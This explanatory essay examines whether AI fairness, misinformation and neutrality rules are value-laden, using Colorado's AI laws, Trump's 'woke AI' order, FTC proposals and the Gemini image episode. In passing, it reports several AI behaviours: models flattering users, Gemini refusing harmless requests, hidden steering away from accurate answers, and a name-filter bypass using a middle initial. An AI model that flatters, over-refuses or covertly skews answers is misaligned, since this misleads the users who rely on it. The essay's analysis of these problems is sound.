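# Are Fairness and Misinformation Requirements on AI Systems Value-Laden?

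## What the requirements ask, and what "value-laden" means

Fairness and misinformation requirements are rules that require people who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prevent discrimination and limit false or misleading information. Critics call such rules value-laden, meaning that they depend on judgments about what is good, fair or important as well as on facts and logic. Two American rules are central to the dispute. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an act that required companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies that buy language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to buy only those that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

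Opponents of each rule call it ideological. When the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado's act, the head of its Civil Rights Division, Harmeet Dhillon, objected to laws that make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration's policy professes neutrality but would in practice make companies conform to the administration's own ideology.

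### Kinds and forms of requirement

A fairness requirement forbids a system from treating people worse, or producing worse results for them, because of a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are traits that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or religion. The Colorado General Assembly's act *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists twelve, including veteran status, genetic information and limited proficiency in English, and adds any other trait that state or federal law protects.

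Misinformation requirements concern what a system tells people. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it, so a chatbot that accidentally gives voters the wrong polling date produces misinformation. A neutrality requirement forbids a system from favoring a political or ideological side. Trump's order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) reproduces in full, combines misinformation and neutrality requirements in two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

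Governments can put any of these demands in a regulation, a purchasing condition or a voluntary standard. A regulation binds a company whether or not it does business with the government. Colorado repealed its 2024 act in May 2026, before it took effect, but the replacement is also a regulation. Under the replacement, the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

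A purchasing condition binds only companies that want the sale. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and to include terms that let an agency end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The condition is still in force. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reported on an October 2026 memo containing template language for military buyers and a reminder that compliance is mandatory.

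The best-known American example of a voluntary standard is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. NIST is now revising the framework, and the White House has instructed the agency to remove the references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The same administration also requires the AI models it buys to be truthful.

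These forms overlap. Colorado's 2024 act measured a company's risk management partly against the NIST framework, which made a voluntary document part of a legal test. A purchasing condition can also affect people who have no dealings with the government. The Brennan Center argues that a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change is likely to get much the same answers as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. That is true only if companies sell the government the same model they sell everyone else.

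### How a developer shapes a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. The developer can influence its output at four points, in this order.

1. **Training text.** The developer gathers an enormous body of writing and adjusts the model until it predicts that writing well. What the developer includes, leaves out or repeats affects what the model later produces. Jim Secreto, a former official in the Biden administration, made the point in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025): models reflect their data, "including all the contradictions and biases in human language".
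2. **Post-training.** A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. Paid annotators around the world do much of the checking, and they need instructions about what a good answer is. Those instructions find their way into the model.
3. **System prompt.** This is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without any retraining. Vought lists it among the things agencies may ask vendors about, and takes a special interest in how it tells a model to respond when information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation".
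4. **Output filters.** A separate check blocks certain requests or answers. Filters are crude. The Brennan Center recounts how users discovered in 2024 that ChatGPT refused to answer questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain. Adding a middle initial to the name was enough to get a reply.

Deliberate shaping of this kind, towards accuracy, safety, equality or any other objective, is steering. The same techniques stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb and could make it deny climate change, so the technique alone doesn't show whether the objective is contested. Both camps in the American dispute describe the same techniques. The Brennan Center fears that companies will use instructions, favoured sources and selected training data to please the administration. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)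 reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and brought the lawsuit, argued that the state's law would force it to retrain the model, add guardrails or change the weight of different training data.

A model released without any steering would still have tendencies, because its training text has them. A critic who calls a model's answers distorted needs a baseline from which departures count as bias. That baseline could be the unsteered model, an accurate picture of the world, or a world without past discrimination. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different baselines in mind.

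### Systems that score people

Many fairness laws are aimed at a different kind of system, which need not involve a chatbot or any text. To predict which borrowers will repay, a bank can mark which of its past loans went bad and have a program find the patterns that went with repayment. The program then scores each new applicant, and the bank lends to those above a cut-off. Employers can rank job applicants in the same way. The people who build such a system choose which past records to use, what outcome to predict, which facts about an applicant the program can use, and where to set the cut-off.

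Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data to produce predictions, rankings, scores and similar outputs about individuals. The 2024 act applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as education, work, loans, housing, insurance or health care. It exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in such a decision. The act would not normally have covered a language model that helped somebody draft a letter, but it would have covered the same model once an employer used it to rank applicants.

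Some fairness rules govern decisions such as who gets a mortgage, and others govern what a chatbot tells people about race. An argument that one kind of rule writes an ideology into AI may not apply to the other. The distinction is less clear for general-purpose models, since one product can both assess mortgage applications and answer questions about race.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

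Suppose a warehouse company receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and a program chooses whom to interview. If the program takes five points off every woman's score, the company is engaging in disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

Now suppose the program is not given anyone's sex, but marks down applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history. More of the women have such a gap because more of them stopped work to look after children. The program passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. This is disparate impact, which means a worse result for one group from a rule or system that does not mention the group, whether or not anyone intended it.

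A company with these numbers has not necessarily broken the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, an employer can defend such a result by showing that the criterion is related to the job and necessary to the business. Colorado's 2024 act covered both kinds of discrimination with the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Because of the word "unlawful", which differences counted depended on existing discrimination law.

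The Justice Department objects to liability for unintentional impact. In its complaint, as Barnes & Thornburg describe it, the department argues that liability based on "statistics alone" pushes companies to engineer their models with demographics in mind, and that where places are limited, helping one group means discriminating against another. In the warehouse example, if there are only 100 interviews, an even split means ten fewer men get one. The company could reach that split by adding points to women's scores, which is disparate treatment of men, or it could stop marking down career gaps for everybody. The二 second change would probably narrow the difference without judging any applicant by sex, though the company would be making it with sex in mind. The department's objection is much stronger against the first remedy than against the second.

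### Four ways a requirement can be value-laden

People who call a requirement value-laden may mean quite different things by it.

People who call a requirement value-laden may mean that its goal reflects a value judgment. Colorado's legislators chose to protect veterans and people with limited English, but did not include party membership on their list. They also exempted systems whose sole purpose is to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so they cared about something besides identical treatment. Trump's order also has goals that reflect values. One of its complaints is that a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which presupposes that historical accuracy matters more in such pictures than varied representation. Plenty of people would agree, but that is still a ranking of values. A speed limit also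 ranks safety above getting somewhere quickly. Every law is value-laden in this sense, so calling a law value-laden is a weak objection to it.

A second source of values is wording that both describes and evaluates. Calling a hiring process "unfair" describes it and condemns it. "Misleading" also involves evaluation, because a statement can be entirely true and still mislead by what it omits, and somebody has to judge which omissions matter. Words used in calls for neutrality, such as "ideological" and "dogma", are evaluative too, since few people apply them to their own convictions. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported on a new contract clause from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the federal government. The clause reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,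 a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people".

Choosing a threshold involves values even when a requirement's wording is clear. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring tests: if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they would generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the warehouse example pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, so the program falls short of this threshold. Arithmetic can't settle whether the threshold should be four-fifths or nine-tenths. With a stricter threshold, agencies would catch more discrimination but also accuse more employers who did nothing wrong. People who write misinformation rules face the same choice when they decide how much evidence it takes to label a claim false. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk,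 the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, which people must weigh when they set a standard of proof.

Finally, a critic who calls a requirement value-laden may mean that it helps some groups more than others. Suppose a rule says that chatbots must give the correct date of an election. Its goal is modest, its wording is plain, and it has no threshold to dispute. It would still help one party more if that party's supporters had been hearing the wrong date more often. Few people would call the rule partisan for that reason, which suggests that unequal benefit alone is weak evidence of bias. It is stronger evidence when the people who wrote the rule could foresee the unequal benefit and had an equally good alternative that avoided it.

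### Neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect

"Neutral" is as ambiguous as "value-laden", and a football referee can illustrate its meanings. A referee who does not want either team to win has neutrality of aim. Neutrality of justification means not relying on a contested view for one's reasons. A referee has it when the reasons for awarding a penalty come from rules that both teams accept, and not from an opinion about which club deserves the title. Neutrality of effect would require that the decisions not help one team more than the other. No referee achieves this, because strictness hurts a team that tackles hard, leniency helps it, and not calling a foul is also a decision.

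The federal principle of ideological neutrality mainly concerns intent. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order directed the budget office to let vendors meet this openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Read literally, the principle permits a model that leans to one side because of its training text, and it permits a lean that the developer discloses. The purchasing agency's clause comes closer to requiring neutral effects, because a test for ideological content examines what the model produces, regardless of intent. Colorado's 2024 act also covered effects, but on groups of people rather than political views.

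The federal rule is more open to challenge on its justification. The order's opening section describes DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and its neutrality principle forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Someone who favours diversity programmes could not accept those reasons. Vought omitted the words "such as DEI" when he restated the principle for agencies five months later. The shorter version names no particular ideology, but it still implements the order and rests on the order's authority.

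### What divides the parties

Showing that a rule contains a value judgment therefore settles rather little. The parties differ over four more specific questions.

One question is whether fairness reduces accuracy. Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". The Brennan Center points to cases where bias itself causes errors. It says language models associate the word "Muslim" with anger and make more mistakes in Arabic and Urdu, so a military that relies on them may misidentify civilians as threats.

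Another question is whether anyone can identify misinformation impartially. A wrong election date is easy to identify, but a disputed scientific finding or a true statistic that leaves a false impression is much harder. A rule that covers the wrong date may be written broadly enough to cover all three.

It is also unclear whether a test can establish neutrality. Vought suggests that agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Whoever writes the pairs has to decide which questions are equivalent, and whether an even-handed model should answer both sides equally warmly when one side has stronger evidence.

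The last question is who may decide all this: a legislature, a court, a purchasing officer or the company that trains the model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the purchasing agency's pared-down clause, but told Will that even its mild demand for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity leaves an official some room to compel a vendor to act.

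## The view that bias and misinformation rules write a government's values into AI

Opponents of bias rules for AI complain that the rules make models worse, are political and compel speech. These complaints form a single argument, which might be called the distortion argument. Its strongest version has four premises.

1. People consult a model because they want accurate answers, or at least the best answers the developer can manage.
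2. A rule against unequal results gives developers a reason to change outputs that has nothing to do with accuracy.
3. That reason comes from a theory of justice that many citizens reject.
4. The state's penalties force every developer to act on the theory, which turns one side of a public dispute into an orthodoxy.

If all four are true, a government that passes such a rule puts its own values into answers that people take for plain information.

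The companies' own advertising supports the first premise. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement against hidden steering. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the agency starts by observing that AI companies have for years marketed their products as giving the most reliable answer possible. People who ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually can't check the reply, so they depend on the developer having aimed at the truth.

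The warehouse program also illustrates the second premise. If career gaps do predict who will leave within a year, a rule against unequal results still gives the company a reason to ignore them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to Colorado's law, under which a company that steers its system to comply may be deceiving its customers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate.

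The third premise concerns the reason for the change. Anyone who calls the warehouse program unjust has to believe that an employer should be held responsible for a difference that began with how couples divide childcare. Many people believe this, but others think an employer has done its duty once it judges every applicant by the same relevant standard. Both sides accept the pass rates of 60 and 40, so more data about pass rates would not end the disagreement.

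The fourth premise explains why a law is worse than a slanted product. Readers who dislike a newspaper's politics can buy another, but a law binds all the competitors. It may also reach well beyond the place that passed it. Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, that companies generally can't build fifty versions of the same chatbot, so a strict rule in a large state such as California becomes a national standard. They call this the "Sacramento effect". On this account, a Texan could get answers shaped by legislators in another state, whom Texans have no say in electing.

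### The reasons in Trump's executive order

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July order on language models, makes this argument briefly in Section 1. It says Americans will use AI to learn skills, take in information and manage their daily lives, so they need reliable outputs, which "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort. It singles out DEI as an existential threat to reliable AI, describing it as an ideology that "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes."

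The order's account of DEI in AI has four parts:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how models represent the races and sexes;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating by race or sex.

These charges are different. Almost anyone would fault a model that suppresses a fact, and supporters of fairness rules also oppose discrimination. The list of concepts is more difficult. Critical race theory is a school of legal scholarship that treats racism as built into laws and institutions, and intersectionality holds that traits such as race and sex can combine to produce disadvantages that neither explains alone. People argue about how much these ideas explain. A model can describe them accurately, or it can assume them when a user asked for something else. The order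 doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it offers no argument that using the concepts makes an answer false.

It gives three examples as evidence and names none of the models. The first is the altered popes and Vikings, to which it adds the Founding Fathers. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, another model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone, meaning refer to them as the wrong gender, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

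Only the example of the historical figures is a plain inaccuracy. The refusal to celebrate white people's achievements treats people unequally by race, so the complaint about it is a fairness complaint, and a rule against disparate treatment might cover it. The answer about the nuclear apocalypse is a moral judgment that nearly everyone would think absurd, but no historical record or measurement shows it to be wrong. The examples are good evidence that some models had behaved badly, but weaker evidence that the common fault was a loss of truth.

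Section 1 also says that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...", and it presents the order as a rule about what the government buys. That restraint makes the order easier to reconcile with the fourth premise, because a customer who insists on a certain product has less power over the market than a legislator does.

### The Gemini images

The order's example of the popes and Vikings matches an episode from February 2024, which critics of "woke AI" have cited ever since. At the start of that month, Google added an image generator that could depict people to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon noticed that it gave historical figures implausible ethnicities. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to produce images of white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image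 tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, were calling Google "woke". On Thursday, February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The images had gone viral that same week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day, Google's senior vice president responsible for the feature published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had built the feature on its image model Imagen 2, then tuned it to avoid known problems with such tools, including violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to suit users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want every figure to be of one ethnicity, so Google tuned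 Gemini to show a range of people.

Google's tuning made no exceptions for requests where a range of people was clearly out of place, so the model applied the same preference for variety to Vikings as to dog walkers. This also explains the odd soldiers. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and classed some harmless requests as sensitive, which explains at least some of the refusals. Raghavan added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

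This differs from the account in the executive order, in which the developer had trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy. As Raghavan described it, Google wanted variety where the request left room for it and accuracy where it did not, but failed to separate the two cases. Google had an obvious interest in calling this a mistake. Still, it is hard to see who at Google would have wanted images of Black Nazi soldiers, which offended people of every political persuasion. The mistake Raghavan described is also common in software, where programmers often write a general rule and forget the exceptions.

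Defenders of fairness rules reply that no law had required Google to do any of this. Colorado's legislature passed its act three months later, and that act covers "consequential decisions" about people, which do not include generating a picture of a Viking. Google had tuned its product for commercial reasons, and it turned the feature off when the public laughed at it.

That reply is correct, and it limits what the episode can show. Gemini is good evidence that a developer who steers a model towards an aim other than accuracy can unintentionally make it produce false pictures across a whole class of requests. It is not evidence that governments cause this. It even lends some support to the case for having no rules of either kind, since ridicule and competition got a response from Google within days. A supporter of the distortion argument can answer that a company facing a penalty would have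 been slower to switch the tuning off. That may be so, but the prediction assumes a law that covers images, and Colorado's did not.

### Misinformation and pressure behind the scenes

Officials may have made requests even where no law existed, and the critics' case against misinformation rules relies heavily on this possibility. The case has the same structure as the distortion argument, but it concerns truth instead of equality. Someone has to decide what is false to apply a rule against false information, and if the government decides, its errors and interests enter the model along with its knowledge.

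Officials make mistakes. Suppose a health agency announces that a new infection spreads by touch, and researchers establish six months later that it spreads through the air. A model required to treat the agency's advice as true would have misled people for those six months and wrongly corrected users who had already worked out the right answer. Governments also want people to believe certain things about unemployment, a war or their own conduct. A government that can define misinformation on those subjects has power over what voters can learn about it.

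Officials can also get what they want without a rule. A White House aide can call a company that hopes for federal contracts and express disappointment. There is then no regulation for a court to strike down, and the public may never hear about the call.

In *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden White House of a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon censor books, videos and posts, some of them true. It reported that by the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in direct response to the administration's criticism. The committee's majority was investigating its political opponents, and a company may change a policy because officials persuaded it rather than frightened it. But a government can punish a company in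 ways a critical newspaper can't, so even a polite request from the White House puts some pressure on it.

The committee extended the inquiry to AI on March 13, 2025, when its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Adobe. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, Jordan wanted essentially all communications since January 2020 about moderating, suppressing or restricting the inputs, outputs or training data of AI models, including the companies' internal discussions of their contacts with the Biden administration. Engadget called the letters subpoenas, which compel an answer. The House Judiciary Committee's public list, *Letters*, records them as requests for information and uses "subpoena" only for other letters.

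Jordan theorized that Biden's policies on "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", including an executive order calling for rules on the subject, had pressed private companies to censor speech. Engadget described the inquiry as an attempt to connect "seemingly distant dots" and pointed out that companies such as Nvidia and Adobe don't run platforms for speech. The letters only request evidence, so they don't prove the theory. But they cover the period when Google launched Gemini's image generator, and if they turn up a message from an official asking Google for more varied pictures, it would seriously weaken the reply that the company had acted alone.

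Jordan's letters also show that this argument is hard to apply to only one side. A committee chairman who demands five years of records on how companies handle bias is pressuring them too, and a cautious company might respond by doing less about bias.

### Two camps that share an enemy

People who accept the distortion argument agree that states like Colorado should not impose bias rules on AI, but they disagree about what the federal government should do instead.

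The Trump administration and its allies want government to require neutrality. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", and Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser, designed the order. Sacks said that, of the ideologies the administration had in mind, "really DEI is the main one". At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a financial reason to listen, since each had recently won a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

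A year later this camp moved beyond purchasing with the FTC's proposed statement, which applies to products that companies sell to the public. The order had advised hesitation in that market. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, invited the public to report what the FTC's announcement of the proposal called "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

The R Street Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute belong to a second camp, which distrusts both bias rules and federal accuracy policing. In the summer of 2026, both sent comments to the FTC that began by agreeing with the agency about Colorado and then told it not to go ahead.

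Purnell and Thierer mainly argue that a state violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech when it orders companies to build an ideology into their systems, whereas a company that chooses to do so is exercising its own First Amendment right. They accuse the FTC of conflating the two and so repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce its policy, the agency would have to compare what each company says about its model's leanings with the model's code and outputs, and rule on whether the description was honest enough. They liken this to making video game studios declare their politics before a release. Buyers already learn about a game's politics from reviews, and they can learn about a chatbot's from published bias tests. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single national framework, and they expect future administrations of either party to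 abuse a power to police slant.

Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026), in a *Public Comment* for Cato, focus more on what developers do. They argue that choosing training data, selecting sources, setting a tone and deciding when to withhold an answer are all editorial decisions. Their examples include xAI's pursuit of what it calls "objective truth" and OpenAI's decision to rework a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. In their view, a law that tells developers which outputs count as biased therefore interferes with expression, though they acknowledge that preventing discrimination is a laudable goal.

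The Cato Institute comment applies the same reasoning to the FTC. In the precedents the agency relies on, companies had made claims that anyone could check. One said its product prevented disease but had no study to support it, and another promised no hidden fees but charged them. AI companies' slogans can't be checked this way. No laboratory trial could confirm or refute xAI's advertising of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Many Americans disagreed when Fox News called itself "Fair & Balanced", but few would want a federal agency to punish the network for it.

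Inserra and colleagues also ask how the FTC would tell an agenda from an error, and whether a chatbot that keeps favouring a view with strong evidence behind it is distorted or accurate. Americans disagree about immigration, guns, religion and much else, so any answer will disappoint many users. They predict that companies will follow the views of whoever is in office. For example, a developer that prefers to emphasise biological sex could face a later FTC that considers affirming gender identity more accurate. Cato proposes instead to teach people how to judge what a chatbot tells them.

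This second position is more consistent because it holds Colorado and the federal government to the same standard. It also protects users less. If a developer secretly trained a popular model to slant its answers about a political party, Cato and R Street would rely on journalists, researchers and competitors to discover it.

### Which premise carries the weight

The third and fourth premises can't support the conclusion on their own. A law that forbids employers to reject women for being women also rests on a theory of justice that some people reject, and the state enforces the law with penalties. The administration doesn't object to that law, and it condemns sex discrimination in its own order. Opponents of AI bias rules therefore need to show how these rules differ from ordinary discrimination law, and the two camps give different answers.

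For the administration the difference is accuracy, so its case depends on the second premise. That premise is about a system's outputs, and it could be true of one system and false of another. It also assumes that there is a right answer for an output to depart from. A request for a picture of a Viking has something close to a right answer, but a request for a picture of a person walking a dog does not, and a model that draws a white man every time is no more accurate than one that varies the person. Google's tuning distorted the pictures of Vikings, but it is much harder to say what it distorted in a picture of a dog walker.

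For Cato and R Street, the difference is that a model's output is speech. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's essay on immigration, but less so for a score that ranks applicants for a warehouse job, because the applicants never see the score and it expresses no opinion that anyone wants to publish. The argument is therefore weakest when applied to most of what Colorado's 2024 act covered.

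The first premise causes a different problem if critics take it strictly. If users want accuracy and any other aim distorts, a developer distorts its model by having it refuse to explain how to build a bomb, keep answers short or speak gently to someone in distress. Cato gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which the Trump administration blocked over security concerns. Anthropic released it again with filters that pass certain questions to less capable models. Users who ask those questions get worse answers than they expected, which looks like deception under the FTC's theory, even though the company was addressing the government's own concerns. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a misunderstanding of how developers build these systems and of what "accurate" means.

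In a narrower version of this view, critics object only when a developer deliberately steers a model away from a correct answer and hides this from users, which is how Frankfurt Kurnit describes the FTC's theory. Developers could still use safety filters and a gentle tone if they disclosed them. But disclosure would also excuse a bias correction. The FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by stating clearly that its model pursues aims users wouldn't expect, so a developer could follow Colorado's law and disclose this without misleading anyone. Critics could still object to compulsion, but that objection applies equally to a government that compels neutrality.

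## The view that neutrality is itself a choice of values

People who object to bias rules often propose neutrality instead, as though a model that took no side would have no values in it. Their opponents reply that designing a neutral model also requires some idea of what counts as neutral and why neutrality matters. Some of their arguments for this are much better than others.

### Whether a model has an untouched state

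The idea that steering makes a model less accurate depends on the assumption that the model would be accurate if developers left it alone. ZwillGen considers this assumption the basic flaw in the FTC's proposed statement. An unsteered model only reflects its training text and has no store of facts. Developers make it more reliable with further training, instructions and controls, so its accuracy is a result of steering.

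ZwillGen cites studies in which models could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Developers also have to decide how confident a model must be to give an answer instead of "I don't know." A cautious setting produces fewer false answers but more useless ones, and no setting is correct by default.

Developers also have to work to keep a model balanced. Users like agreement, so models drift towards flattering them. A developer who trains a model to resist this may be overriding what users want or protecting them from error. ZwillGen complains that the FTC's reasoning doesn't address this problem. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add that the people who rate a model's answers bring their own biases, often unintentionally. Answers are also partly random, so a model that is balanced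 on average can still lean in a particular reply.

To show that there is often no "best" answer to depart from, ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini both chose Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, but in different orders. Their runners-up differed more. Only ChatGPT listed Walt Disney, only Claude listed Rosa Parks, and only Gemini listed Dwight Eisenhower. It was also unclear whether Einstein counted as American, since he became a citizen only in middle age.

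ZwillGen's example is only an illustration, because it used a single prompt, and the question had no right answer. If ZwillGen had asked who was president in 1950, the chatbots would presumably have agreed on Harry Truman. A thermometer is entirely a product of engineering, but it can still be wrong about the temperature. ZwillGen's own account assumes that an engineered system can be right or wrong, because it describes developers replacing a model's guesses with "verified answers".

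A defender of the FTC also doesn't need to assume that a model has a natural state. The agency's test is whether a company intentionally produced a worse output to serve another objective. Suppose a developer builds two versions of a model, finds that one makes fewer mistakes about crime statistics, and releases the other because the staff dislike the figures. Both versions are engineered, and the company knows which is worse. ZwillGen's argument therefore works against treating the unsteered model as neutral, but accuracy can still serve as a standard where people can check the answer. The argument is strongest on questions of importance, blame and fairness, which people can't settle by checking.

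### Whether the middle is neutral

A developer can't avoid taking sides by putting the model halfway between them. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) shows why with an example. Suppose the state can supply some good in any amount, and its two citizens want –4 and 6. If it supplies 1, each citizen is 5 away from what they want. Then a third citizen arrives who wants 1. The average of the three wishes is still 1, but supplying that amount now gives the third citizen exactly what they want, while the other two are still 5 away. Any other amount is closer to one of the first two wishes than to the other, so no amount is equally distant from all three.

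The state could get close to equal treatment by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants. An amount of 1,000, for example, is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from the three wishes. Iwasa puts the chance of finding a neutral point at almost zero when there are millions of citizens and many goods to weigh against each other.

If those numbers are changes in yearly immigration, in hundreds of thousands, then a chatbot that recommends admitting 100,000 more people is recommending the third citizen's position. Fisher and colleagues likewise point out that the moderate views between left and right are themselves political positions. The middle also changes over time. The centre of American opinion on same-sex marriage was far from today's in 1990, so a model that always gave the middle answer would have had to change it as public opinion changed.

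Unlike a government, which has to settle on one level of immigration, a chatbot can explain what all three citizens want and why. Somebody still has to decide which views belong in that explanation. This is a real difficulty, though it is unrelated to midpoints. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that people will dispute which views are "reasonable", and that giving a weak view equal room can mislead readers about its merits.

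The best-known philosophical defenders of neutrality asked the state to disregard certain reasons, not to keep an equal distance from competing views. For example, a judge deciding custody between a Catholic parent and a Muslim parent can disregard both religions without looking for a midpoint between them. Iwasa dismisses the versions of neutrality proposed by the American philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin as "no more than rhetoric", but the midpoint argument doesn't support that verdict. It gives developers good reason not to assume that the centre is safe, but it is a poor argument against neutrality in general.

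### Whether leaving things alone is neutral

The philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Critics of neutrality often conclude that staying out is a way of taking sides. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose discussion Iwasa follows, concluded more carefully that the father may well be neutral but is being unfair to the weaker child.

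Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, developed a more precise version of this argument in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours. Until 1937 the Court struck down minimum wage laws and other protections for workers on similar grounds. As *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) summarises his view, Sunstein thought the judges' mistake was to treat the market as part of nature and use it as the baseline for judging what the state did, so that leaving wages and hours alone looked neutral and helping workers looked partisan. This differs from a common criticism of the judges, that they were too willing to overrule legislatures.

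Sunstein objected that the market was itself a product of law. A baker's earnings depended on property and contract rules that courts had made and the state enforced. When New York limited working hours, it replaced one legal arrangement with another. Sunstein later called the mistake "status quo neutrality" and argued that a government needs a reason to leave things as they are just as much as it needs one to change them.

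Sunstein applied the same idea to discrimination law in The American Prospect (1990). The Court was moving towards prohibiting only overt discrimination, which would let a law stand even if it had severe effects on one race or sex. He thought this rested on a belief that nothing was wrong with the current distribution of benefits and burdens between the races and the sexes. The same criticism applies to the Justice Department's objection to liability for unintentional impact.

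Suppose that for years a bank's loan officers rejected applicants from the south side of a city more often than equally reliable applicants from the north side. Of 1,000 applicants from each side, 800 would have repaid, but the officers approved 700 from the north and 400 from the south. The bank then trains a program to predict its officers' decisions. The program's data includes addresses but not race, and it approves about 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones.

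If the bank now adjusts the program to approve more southerners, its decisions will depart from its past ones but more closely match who repays. Someone who takes the past decisions as the baseline will say this adds a bias, while someone who takes repayment as the baseline will say it removes one. Most people, including most shareholders, would choose repayment here.

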